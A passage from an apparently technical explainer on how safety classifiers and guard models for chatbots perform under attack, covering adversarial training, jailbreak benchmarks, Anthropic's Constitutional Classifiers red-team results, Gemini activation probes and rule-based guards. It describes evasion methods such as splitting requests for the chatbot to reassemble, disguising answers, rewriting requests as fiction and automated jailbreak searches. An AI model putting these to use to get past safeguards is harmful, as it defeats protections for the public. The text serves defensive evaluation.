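In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues found that attacks on small artificial networks closely followed the directions predicted from overlaps between features. Only 5% of attacks transferred between networks with different arrangements of features, compared with 98% when the arrangements were very similar. The researchers conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but they do not claim that it is necessary.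 *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) describes superposition as at least one cause of adversarial examples.

### Why text is different

An attacker can change every pixel of an image slightly, but cannot do the same to a text. The encoder maps each token in a fixed vocabulary to a vector, and most points between two such vectors correspond to no token, so the attacker has to replace, add, remove or reorder whole tokens or characters. That makes the search harder, but a single replacement can change the representation far more than a slight change to one pixel. The formula for a linear head still gives the maximum change in its logit for a given change in the representation, but the attacker can reach only representations that some text produces.

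Nobody can check all the possible changes to an input. For a 512-token input and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 26 million ways to replace one token and more than 300 trillion ways to replace two. Most of these replacements would turn the text into nonsense or change its meaning.

It is also unclear which changes a gate should withstand. Image researchers can set a limit such as 8/255 per pixel, but there is no agreed way to measure how far a text has moved from its original meaning. The number of changed words is a poor measure, because deleting "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a good paraphrase may replace nearly every word and preserve it. Software can estimate how similar two texts are, but it often relies on another neural network, which also makes errors.

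Testing a safety gate only on rewordings that keep a request's meaning may be too narrow, because an attacker can rewrite the whole request as long as it still leads to the same harmful answer or action. Any figure for a guard model's robustness therefore depends on which rewordings the testers tried. This matters for detectors that respond mainly to wording, as some of those Biswas tested did.

### Adversarial training

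Ordinary training lowers the average loss, which can make the worst case worse. Gilmer and colleagues showed this with a network whose initial weights separated the two spheres perfectly. Training reduced its average loss, but after 1,000 steps attacks could find errors.

Adversarial training minimises the loss on the most damaging permitted version of each example:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ(x) of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

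Here θ stands for the network's weights, E for the average over the training data, L for the loss, and Δ(x) for the set of permitted changes to x. The inner maximum represents the attacker and the outer minimum the developer. In practice, a program searches for a damaging change to each training example, updates the weights to classify the changed example correctly, and repeats. The search may miss the worst change, so low training loss does not prove that the network is robust. Proving robustness requires the certification methods covered in a later section.

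For a linear classifier, no search is necessary. The worst-case loss on a harmful example with logit z is

ln(1 + e^(−(z − s))), where s = e × Σ_i |w_i|

The first e in this formula is the base of natural logarithms, and the e in s is the permitted change per coordinate. In the example with 4,096 coordinates, the loss rises from 0.13 to 2.21. Increasing a weight now helps, on average, only if the coordinate's class averages are further from zero than the permitted change. Otherwise the larger weight helps the attacker more than the classifier, so training tends to drop these fragile features.

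*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) tested this on artificial data in which the researchers had chosen which features would be fragile. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly those features. The paper argues that the network then has fewer features to represent, so they overlap less, which connects the fragile-feature and superposition explanations.

### Accuracy under attack and on ordinary images

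Dropping fragile features also discards information that helps with ordinary inputs. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers on the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary ones. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under a standard set of four attacks. Clean accuracy is the share it gets right without an attack. The most robust network in each test had the following results:

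| Images and largest change per pixel | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy of the best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* lists an ordinary network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, so adversarial training makes a large difference. But even the best network fails on about a quarter of the attacked images, in a test with only ten classes and tiny changes to each image. The newest networks in Bunzel's comparison date from 2024, and the exact record is uncertain because *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a different network first on CIFAR-10.

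Part of the gap in clean accuracy exists because the best ordinary networks have better designs. When Bunzel compared networks of the same design, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The figures for ordinary networks came from published results, so other differences in training may have contributed to the gap. For a safety gate, lower clean accuracy would mean more errors in everyday traffic.

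### Dependence on the attacks used in training

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kinds and sizes of change that developers include in the set Δ(x). Crawford and colleagues tested three CIFAR-10 networks against increasingly large changes:

| Training | No attack | 3/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt from robust features | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
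| Adversarial | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% | 14.2% |

The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell from 61.6% to 14.2% when the permitted change doubled from 8/255 to 16/255. The middle row shows a repeat of another experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, who rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on these images helped against the smallest changes but hardly at all at 8/255. Crawford and colleagues found that the network had learned fragile features again, so filtering the data did not replace adversarial training.

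The kind of change matters as well as its size. A limit on each pixel permits slight changes everywhere, while a limit on the total change permits large changes to a few pixels. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that testing with several limits finds failures that testing with only one misses. For text, developers have to build the set of permitted changes from rewordings and known attacks. A guard that learns these examples may still fail on a new style of attack. Developers can test for this weakness by deliberately attacking the guard.

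### Why a fooled classifier is often confident

An attacker can change the input by more than is needed to reverse the verdict, which can make the classifier more confident in the wrong answer. In the linear example, changes of 0.01 lowered the logit from 2 to −2.1, which gave a confidence of 89% in "harmless". Changes of 0.02 lower the logit to −6.2 and raise that confidence to 99.8%. The gate may send a case for review if its score is just past the threshold, but an attacker with room for a larger change can avoid that.

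The network that misclassified 89.4% of the changed digits had an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. After Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network of the same type on attacked digits, its error rate under attack fell to 17.9%, but its average confidence in the remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. One possible explanation is that the attack adds fragile features that normally accompany the wrong class, and these raise the network's confidence as they would for a genuine member of that class.

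Recalibrating on ordinary data does not correct the scores of inputs altered by an attacker, because the correction depends only on the logit. Suppose 0.2% of ordinary inputs with a logit of −6.2 are harmful. Recalibration correctly gives that group a score of 0.002, but it gives the same score to a harmful input that an attacker has altered to produce that logit.

Including attacked inputs in the calibration data changes the score but does not make it reliable. If half the inputs with a logit of −6.2 were attacks, the correct score there would be about 0.5. But that share depends on how many attacks people send and how far they push each logit, and attackers can change both after the developer has fitted the correction.

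## How guard models hold up under deliberate attack

In an experiment included in their survey, Wang and colleagues tested nine published defences against nine jailbreak methods and judged them on security, efficiency and utility. Three of the defences ran in separate versions for prompts and answers, and a fourth, SelfDefend, ran with two different instructions, making 13 configurations in total.

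Two rates measure security. The pass rate is the share of attacks that the guard fails to stop. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that get past the guard and also draw a harmful answer from the chatbot. GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. Efficiency is the delay and GPU memory that the guard adds, and utility is its false-alarm rate on ordinary instructions and on harmless prompts that look toxic.

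The table gives a selection of the results with Llama 3 8B as the chatbot. The last column shows X-Teaming, in which several language models plan a conversation and revise it in response to the chatbot's replies:

| Guard | What it checks | Average attack success | Average pass rate | X-Teaming success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.7% | – | 91% |
| GuardReasoner | Prompt | 13.5% | 28.0% | 92% |
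| GuardReasoner | Answer | 14.1% | 14.1% | 95% |
| WildGuard | Prompt | 14.3% | 35.2% | 96% |
| GradientCuff | Chatbot's gradients | 14.8% | 26.9% | 64% |
| Prompt Guard | Prompt | 16.3% | 59.7% | 91% |
| Llama Guard | Prompt | 22.7% | 70.4% | 91% |

The best guard reduced the average attack success rate by less than half. With 12 of the 13 configurations, X-Teaming still succeeded 85% to 97% of the time, about the same as the 91% with no guard. Rates slightly above 91% do not show that a guard helped the attacker, because X-Teaming writes new conversations on each run and the test used only 100 harmful requests. Guards that assess the whole conversation did no better.

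An attack that adapts to its target can still fail against a guard model. LLM-Fuzzer, which repeatedly mutates known jailbreak templates, succeeded 49% of the time against the unguarded chatbot but never when WildGuard or Prompt Guard checked the prompts. Its mutations apparently stayed close to patterns that these guards detect.

The attack success rate can make a weak guard look effective because Llama 3 refuses many attacks by itself. Prompt Guard let through all 315 harmful prompts in Bengali, but only 4.4% of them succeeded, the same as without a guard. The pass rate avoids this problem for guards that check prompts. For guards that check answers, the pass rate equals the attack success rate in every test, so the chatbot's own refusals seem to lower the pass rate too. GuardReasoner's pass rates of 14.1% when checking answers and 28.0% when checking prompts are therefore not a fair comparison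 of the two methods.

Stricter guards also block more harmless requests or use more memory and time. One version of SelfDefend blocked 22.1% of harmless prompts that look toxic, and GradientCuff blocked 8.3% of ordinary instructions. GuardReasoner used the most memory and was among the slowest at checking prompts.

Wang and colleagues combined the results into one score by rescaling five measures to a 0–1 scale and averaging them. Prompt Guard scored highest, at 0.83, even though it let through 60% of attacks. The prompt version of GuardReasoner had the lowest attack success rate but came last with 0.51. Delay and memory make up two fifths of the score, so the ranking suits an operator with little computing power better than one for whom a single missed attack could be disastrous.

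### Why the attacks must adapt

Testing a guard on a fixed set of attacks shows how it handles methods its developers could have seen. Real attackers drop the methods that fail and keep the ones that work. Adaptive testing imitates this by telling the attackers how the defence works and letting them adjust.

Guard models can do much worse on new attacks than on public ones, even when the new attacks do not adapt to the guard. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten open guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 that he wrote for the study. Many of his own prompts were disguised as professional or research requests. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best guard overall, was 91.0% accurate on the public prompts and 33.8% accurate on the new ones.

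Harmful prompts made up a larger share of the new set (135 prompts) than of the public set (800 prompts), but this difference explains little of the drop. Even if all of Qwen3Guard's errors on public prompts were misses, it caught at least 85% of the harmful prompts in that set, compared with at most 36% of those in the new set. Young suspects that public test prompts had leaked into the guards' training data. The new prompts may also have been harder, and the study cannot separate the two explanations.

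Young also found that two of the guards sometimes answered a harmful request instead of classifying it. A guard built on a generative language model can still produce any text, so an attack may cause it to answer the request itself.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on two recent Claude models. Fixed disguises, such as encoding or splitting a request, had a confirmed success rate of at most 0.2% in campaigns of 50,000 attempts. A search program that revised its prompts after each reply succeeded far more often. The study also warns against treating refusals as robustness. Fable 5 seemed more resistant to the search largely because it declined to engage, which can also mean that it refuses harmless requests more often.

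An adaptive test can still mislead if the scoring is wrong. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) kept the attack, prompts, guardrail and judge the same and changed only the text that the guardrail could read during scoring. Depending on that text, the guardrail's benefit was statistically significant in three of four comparisons or in none. A stronger attack would not have revealed the problem. When Kramár and colleagues used a program to search for better jailbreaks, their scoring counted a missing response as a successful attack, so the program began to write prompts so long that they crashed the servers.

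Attackers can also try to cause false alarms, for example to make a service unusable. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) describes slight changes to harmless images that made the guard Llama-Guard-3-Vision classify them as unsafe. The guard flagged none of the original images. When each pixel could change by at most 8/255, it flagged 77% to 99% of the altered ones, depending on the dataset and accompanying prompts.

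### Constitutional Classifiers

The strongest published case for neural gates comes from Anthropic, which trains its Constitutional Classifiers on synthetic examples based on a "constitution" of written rules about what the chatbot may help with. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first generation reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38%. A public competition to break it produced one universal jailbreak, a method that works on most harmful questions in a given field.

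Further testing revealed two weaknesses in this design, which checked prompts and answers separately. Attackers could scatter a request among harmless material for the chatbot to reassemble, or have the chatbot disguise its answer so that it looked harmless without the question. Such methods can make the answers less useful. When the researchers applied two of them to difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. Because the loss varied this much between methods, attackers may be able to find others that reduce accuracy even less.

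*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares the previous design with three successors:

- The exchange classifier evaluates the answer together with the prompt while the chatbot is still writing, which makes disguised answers easier to detect.
- The two-stage cascade uses a small classifier to check all traffic and sends about 10% of it to a larger one.
- The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe on the chatbot's own hidden states. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system then combines the two logits with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.

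A harmful answer often has a harmless opening, but the training label covers the whole exchange, so ordinary cross-entropy loss would train the probe to score the opening as harmful too. The researchers instead averaged the logits over 16 tokens at a time and gave the most weight in the loss to the passages that the probe scored as most harmful. The probe could then score a harmless opening as harmless without a large penalty.

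On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks, almost matching a classifier fine-tuned from the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, because their scores agreed with each other less than those of two fine-tuned classifiers did. The researchers chose each combination's weights on the same test data, which slightly favours the combinations.

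### The red-team results

Anthropic tested the complete systems by offering outside participants up to $25,000 or $35,000, depending on the campaign, for jailbreaks that worked on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models graded each answer against a list of key details. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as much as an unguarded model's answer. An attack that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

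| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Share of production traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

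Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. Nobody found an attack that obtained sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. Participants had found four such attacks on the previous generation, after 27 hours on average, and one on the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

Anthropic ran the final system on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, recording its verdicts without enforcing them, and it flagged 0.05% of the traffic. Its false-alarm rate can be at most about 0.05%, because false alarms are only some of the flags. That is far below the false-alarm rates of the strictest guards that Wang and colleagues tested, though those guards were tested on different traffic and covered a much wider range of harms. If 1 exchange in 10,000 were harmful and the system caught all of them, one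 flag in five would be correct.

The evidence for lower cost is much firmer than the evidence for greater robustness, which rests on very few successful attacks. If the final system were as easy to break per query as the previous generation, participants would find 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, but they would still have about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

The test conditions also changed between systems. For the cascade and the final system, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, showed participants the old questions with their grading criteria, and increased the rewards for universal attacks. The systems also guarded different Claude models, although the researchers argue that this matters little because robustness depends mostly on the classifiers. The results are therefore not directly comparable, though the improvement would be more impressive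 if the changes made the later tests harder to pass, as they may have.

A footnote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the cascade was less secure than the programme suggested. Participants had found no attack that got detailed answers to all the questions, but expert attackers outside the programme discovered universal jailbreaks, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The paper does not report a similar breach of the final system.

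The researchers also found that software bugs could let attacks through even when the classifier itself worked. They therefore recommend testing the whole system regularly, both automatically and with human attackers.

### Activation probes in Gemini

Google has also put activation probes into production in Gemini, informed by the work of Kramár and colleagues. Their averaging probe missed nearly all attacks in very long prompts because a few harmful sentences hardly change an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. The probe they selected instead computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one. It missed 3.0% of these attacks, even though it was trained only on short prompts. Training an ordinary probe on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

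Deliberately rewritten attacks remained a problem. For this test, Gemini 2.5 Pro turned each harmful request into a story, and another model checked that the answer was still harmful. The table compares the selected probe with two Gemini models used as judges and with the most sensitive probe in the study:

| Classifier | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
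|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 2.4% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.6% | 33.9% | 0.2% |
| Most sensitive probe | 0.8% | 3.9% | 44.0% |

The selected probe beat both judges on known jailbreaks but missed more of the rewritten attacks. The most sensitive probe caught nearly all of them but also flagged almost half of the long harmless prompts. A variant of the selected probe balanced the two kinds of error better, missing 23.0% of the rewritten attacks and flagging 1.9% of the long harmless prompts. Every probe that missed fewer than 20% of the rewritten attacks flagged more than 10% of those prompts.

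Gemini made only one version of each rewritten attack and did not adjust it to the probe, so these attacks were not a worst case. A procedure that used feedback on whether each attempt had worked was not significantly better in this study. Kramár and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

The probes' main advantage is that they cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model judge. Operators can run a probe on all traffic and use the judge only for uncertain cases. When the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, decided 8% of cases, the combination had a lower weighted error than either classifier alone, though the uncertainty ranges were wide.

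### Gates on current models

Anthropic sets the boundary of Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers so that they also block many requests that are probably harmless. It calls this zone the "safety margin" and made it larger than for earlier models to miss fewer harmful requests. The classifiers work alongside refusal training, access controls and later review of traffic. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that Anthropic has since moved the biology classifier's boundary so that far fewer harmless requests trigger it. The system sends flagged requests to a less capable model, so a false alarm disrupts the user less than a refusal would.

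OpenAI's GPT-5.6 has activation classifiers, according to a summary of its system card by the security company NeuralTrust. If they detect signs of harmful content, the system pauses the answer and runs another check to determine whether it may continue. OpenAI reports using more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks.

Developers usually report figures for the whole system, which do not show how well its classifiers work. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the model answered 1% to 2% of harmful chat requests when users added jailbreaks. The rate was 30% in a test of harmful agent tasks.

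For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the non-profit research organisation FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four models. Its software combined known jailbreak techniques into several hundred thousand prompts. FAR.AI then estimated how much an attacker using this software would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

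Developing an attack on Grok 4.5, a later model than the one in xAI's card, cost $58 for one that worked in every field and $24 for one that worked in cybersecurity alone. An attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The software found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. The Grok results come from different versions and tests, so they do not contradict each other. But a low success rate on a developer's chosen jailbreaks does not guarantee that a search for new ones will be expensive.

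FAR.AI also tested all the safeguards together, so its results do not show whether the classifiers or the models' refusal training accounts for them. It stresses that the two best results do not certify safety. The estimates assume a low-effort attacker, and for some models, expert attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

### What unsuccessful attacks can show

A test in which every attack fails puts an upper limit on the success rate but does not show that the rate is zero. If each attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the probability that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% limit is the value of p at which this probability is 5%:

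(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If n attempts all fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3/n, so 300 failures are still consistent with a success rate of up to 1%. None of the 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's final system produced a jailbreak for all eight questions, which puts the limit at about 15 per million, or one success in 66,000 attempts. An attacker with automated tools could make that many attempts. The test found one high-risk vulnerability, which raises the limit for that category to about 4.7/n, or 24 per million.

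Even these limits are too optimistic because the attempts are not independent. Participants usually try many versions of one idea, and if the idea is bad, all the versions fail. Suppose the 198,000 attempts came from 100 ideas, with about 2,000 versions of each. The test would then be closer to a sample of 100 than of 198,000, and the limit on the share of ideas that work would be 3%.

Future attackers may also differ from the participants. They can learn from each failure, use methods that did not exist during the test, and share any method that works. If no participant found a universal jailbreak in 569,000 queries to the cascade, the formula gives an upper limit of about 5 per million on the success rate. That limit may well hold for further queries by the same participants using the same methods, but it did not apply to the outside experts who broke the system.

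The success rate per query is also a poor measure of the damage one success can do, because an attacker can reuse a universal jailbreak until the operator blocks it. The time or money needed to find the first one is more informative, as long as the figure comes with a description of the attackers. The 30 hours for Anthropic's final system and the $14,000 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol apply to particular participants and one set of software tools, and a more skilled attacker might need much less.

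## Decision heads built from rules, logic and named concepts

Operators can learn little from a guard's score about why it missed an attack. A structured decision head can make the cause easier to find because it calculates the verdict from named predictions, such as "self-harm" or "refusal", using a readable formula.

### Fixed rules over several predictions

The simplest formula is a list of fixed rules. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard with 300 million parameters that predicts several things about a text at once: whether it is safe, which of 14 harm categories apply, which of 11 jailbreak strategies a prompt uses, and whether an answer is a refusal. The guard's input lists the names of these labels before the text, with a marker in front of each name. The encoder processes the labels and the text together, and a small two-layer network turns the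 vector at each marker into a logit for that label.

Fixed rules then combine the predictions. The guard labels a prompt "unsafe" if the main safety prediction is "unsafe", or if it finds any harm category or jailbreak strategy other than "benign". It labels an answer "safe" if it detects a refusal, whatever the main prediction was. A reviewer can see which prediction caused a block, and an operator can remove a rule without retraining the network.

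Reading the rules closely can also reveal weaknesses that a single score would hide. A harm category normally counts as present if its probability reaches 0.5, but if no label reaches 0.5, the software picks the most probable one. A prompt whose most probable labels are violence at 0.30 and "benign" at 0.25 therefore counts as violent, and the gate blocks it even if the main prediction was confidently "safe". The refusal rule can cause the opposite error, cancelling a correct "unsafe" verdict when a harmful answer opens with an apology and the guard misclassifies it as a refusal.

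Joining predictions with "or" catches more harm but adds false alarms. Suppose three detectors each miss 20% of harmful prompts and flag 1% of harmless ones. If their errors were independent, all three would miss 0.8% of harmful prompts, but together they would flag about 3% of harmless ones. GLiGuard's predictions share an encoder, so a disguise that works against one will often work against the others.

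Zaratiana and colleagues measured the effect of the rules on five sets of prompts. The figures are F1 scores in percent:

| Rule for "unsafe" | OpenAI Moderation | Aegis 2.0 | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench | WildGuardTest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety prediction only | 73.0 | 85.7 | 93.4 | 95.8 | 87.4 | 87.0 |
| Safety or harm category | 69.0 | 85.2 | 97.7 | 99.0 | 87.5 | 87.7 |
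| Safety or jailbreak strategy | 70.3 | 84.5 | 95.6 | 98.5 | 87.3 | 87.2 |
| Any of the three | 66.9 | 84.4 | 98.7 | 99.3 | 87.4 | 87.3 |

They adopted the second rule because it had the best average, but the whole gain comes from SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, which consist mostly or entirely of harmful prompts, so extra flags cause few false alarms there. On the other three sets, this rule lowers the average from 82.0 to 80.6. The loss is largest on the OpenAI Moderation set, where most prompts are harmless, as they are in ordinary traffic. For answers, adding harm categories left the average unchanged at 82.7. The ablation does not cover the refusal rule.

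GLiGuard as a whole does well for its size. Its average F1 on prompts is 1.7 points below that of the best guard in the comparison, which has 7 billion parameters. It classifies a short text in 26 milliseconds, compared with 426 for Qwen3Guard-8B. But its rules cannot correct the predictions they combine. The guard classified the fragment "Her email inbox." as a privacy violation, a question about charging for a newsletter as non-violent crime, and some harmful requests inside long fictional stories as safe. GPT-4.1 assigned the harm categories and jailbreak strategies in the training data, so GLiGuard's predictions of these also depend on how accurate those labels are.

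### Small decision trees

A decision tree can express exceptions that a plain list of "or" conditions cannot. At each step, it compares one of the same named scores with a threshold. For example, a tree might first check whether the self-harm score is above 0.6. If it is, the tree blocks the text if it is a request for instructions, but sends it to a reviewer if it describes a personal experience instead. Texts with a self-harm score of 0.6 or lower go on to other checks.

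A reviewer can follow the path any text takes through a decision tree and edit a threshold or verdict along it. This works only while the tree is small. A tree that makes three comparisons per text has at most 8 endings, which one person can check in an afternoon, but a tree that makes ten can have 1,024.

Hard thresholds also make a tree sensitive to small changes in a score. If the self-harm score falls from 0.61 to 0.59, the text may take a different path and receive a different verdict. An attacker may need to move only one score past one threshold. A tree fitted to data can even allow a text because one of its risk scores went up, unless the developer prevents this with the monotone designs covered in the next section.

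### Weighted logic in R²-Guard

GLiGuard's rules treat a probability of 0.51 for violence the same as one of 0.99. *R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) keeps the probabilities and gives each rule a weight. It takes harm-category scores from existing classifiers, including Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service, together with an overall score for "unsafe". Some rules link a category to the verdict ("self-harm implies unsafe"), and others link two categories ("instructions for self-harm imply self-harm").

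A Markov logic network combines the scores and rules. It considers every way of making the variables true or false, and each combination is called a possible world. The weight of a world μ is

F(μ) = Π_i [p_i if μ_i = 1, otherwise 1 − p_i] × exp(Σ_j w_j × h_j(μ))

Here p_i is the classifiers' probability for variable i, w_j is the weight of rule j, and h_j(μ) is 1 if the rule holds in world μ and 0 otherwise. The first part measures how well the world matches the classifiers' probabilities, and the second gives more weight to worlds that satisfy the rules. The final score is the total weight of the worlds in which "unsafe" is true, divided by the total weight of all worlds.

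Suppose the classifiers give self-harm a probability of 0.7 and "unsafe" a probability of 0.48, and the only rule is "self-harm implies unsafe" with a weight of 1. The rule fails in just one of the four worlds, the one where the text is about self-harm but safe:

| Self-harm | Unsafe | Fit with the classifiers | Rule factor | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.7 × 0.48 = 0.336 | 2.718 | 0.913 |
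| yes | no | 0.7 × 0.52 = 0.364 | 1 | 0.364 |
| no | yes | 0.3 × 0.48 = 0.144 | 2.718 | 0.391 |
| no | no | 0.3 × 0.52 = 0.156 | 2.718 | 0.424 |

The two unsafe worlds have a combined weight of 1.305 out of 2.093, so the score rises from 0.48 to 0.62. At a threshold of 0.5, the rule changes the verdict from "allow" to "block".

With one such rule, the calculation reduces to a multiplication. If s is the probability of self-harm and w the weight of the rule, the odds of "unsafe" increase by a factor of

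1 / (1 − s × (1 − e^(−w)))

In the example, the factor is 1.79. The rule is also weaker than a reviewer would expect from the words "self-harm implies unsafe" alone. If self-harm has a probability of 0.99 but the overall classifier gives "unsafe" only 0.05, a rule with a weight of 1 raises the score to just 0.12. For the gate to block the text at a threshold of 0.5, the weight would have to be above about 3.1.

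When several rules each link a category to "unsafe", each rule multiplies the odds in turn. For example, ten rules of weight 1, each for a category with probability 0.2, raise the unsafe score from 0.30 to 0.62. This is reasonable if the ten category scores are independent evidence, but if the same alarming word slightly raised all of them, the network counts that word ten times.

Rules between categories let evidence for one category change the score of another. Suppose the classifiers give "instructions for self-harm" a probability of 0.9, "self-harm" 0.3 and "unsafe" 0.48. A rule that self-harm implies unsafe, with a weight of 1, raises the final unsafe score to 0.53. Adding a rule of the same weight that instructions for self-harm imply self-harm raises it to 0.57, because the network's probability of self-harm is now above the classifier's 0.3.

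### Setting the weights and limiting the cost

Kang and Li fit the weights by minimising cross-entropy, either on labelled examples or on simulated scores. To simulate the scores, a program draws random category scores, discards draws that contradict a rule, and labels each remaining draw unsafe if any category exceeds 0.5. On the two datasets where Kang and Li compared them, simulated data worked about as well as real examples. An operator can therefore use the method without collecting labelled text, but the simulated labels rest on the assumption that a single category score above 0.5 makes a text unsafe.

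The sum over possible worlds doubles in size with each additional variable. Twenty categories and the verdict give 2^21 worlds, or about 2.1 million, for every text. Kang and Li reduce the computation with a probabilistic circuit, which groups related categories and processes one group at a time, updating the unsafe score after each. Four groups of five categories need 4 × 2^6 = 256 worlds. The circuit loses any rule that links categories in different groups, so categories linked by a rule have to be in the same group. In the experiments, the circuit cut the time spent on the logic from 0.112 to 0.006 seconds per text without lowering average performance.

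An operator can add a category without retraining the logic, but has to supply a classifier for it and write the rules that connect it to the other categories. The guard continued to perform well when Kang and Li added hate, sexual content, harassment and violence one after another.

### How much the logic in R²-Guard helps

The most informative comparison is with an ensemble that uses the same classifiers but simply takes the highest category score. Kang and Li measured performance on six datasets with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which averages the share of correct flags over all catch rates. They then measured how many harmful requests from a benchmark called AdvBench each guard flagged at a threshold of 0.5, first in their original form and then after four kinds of attack:

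| Guard | Average AUPRC | No attack | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.772 | 82.4% | 61.2% | 73.8% | 49.1% | 10.1% |
| Ensemble, highest score | 0.816 | 88.3% | 65.6% | 80.2% | 55.7% | 27.8% |
| R²-Guard | 0.869 | 100% | 97.3% | 94.8% | 58.1% | 37.5% |

The gain in AUPRC from 0.816 to 0.869 is good evidence for the logic, because the ensemble used the same classifiers. The attack results are harder to interpret. AdvBench contains only harmful requests, so it cannot measure the false-alarm rate. Rules that link a category to "unsafe" can only raise the score, and a guard that raises many scores will flag more requests at a threshold of 0.5, with or without an attack. Kang and Li did not compare the guards at equal false-alarm rates, so some of R²-Guard's advantage may come from flagging more requests overall.

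The attacks were only partly adaptive. GCG uses a model's gradients to find a string of characters that lowers the guard's score when appended to the input. OpenAI's moderation service does not provide gradients, so Kang and Li searched for strings using a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model they had trained to imitate R²-Guard. The GCG column gives the results for these strings. An attacker with access to all the component classifiers could search against R²-Guard itself, because its logic is a smooth formula that gradients can pass through.

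PAIR and TAP, which have a language model rewrite the whole request after feedback from a target, were far more effective attacks. Against PAIR, R²-Guard flagged only 2.4 percentage points more requests than the ensemble. Kang and Li note that the rewriting sometimes made a request less harmful, for example by turning a gun into a water gun, so some of the missed requests may no longer have deserved a flag. But the result also fits how the guard works, because its rules have little to combine if a rewrite lowers every category score.

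### Concept bottlenecks

R²-Guard and GLiGuard each use a network's overall prediction of "unsafe" alongside their named categories. This prediction can affect the decision without going through the categories, and it comes with no readable reason. If GLiGuard blocks a prompt on that prediction alone, the reviewer can't tell why.

Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020. In these models, the encoder predicts a set of concepts that people have named in advance, and the decision head receives only those predictions. In one of the original applications, a network graded arthritis in knee X-rays. It first predicted signs that a radiologist would look for, such as bone spurs, and then calculated the grade from those predictions.

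For a safety gate, the concepts might be "asks for instructions", "mentions a weapon" and "intends to hurt someone". A linear head could combine them as

logit = −4 + 1.5 × instructions + 1 × weapon + 4 × intent

If a prompt about a battle in a video game scores 0.9, 0.95 and 0.8 on the three concepts, the logit is 1.5 and the harm score is 0.82. A reviewer can see that most of the harm score comes from intent. Since nobody in the prompt intends to hurt a real person, the reviewer sets intent to 0, and the harm score falls to 0.15.

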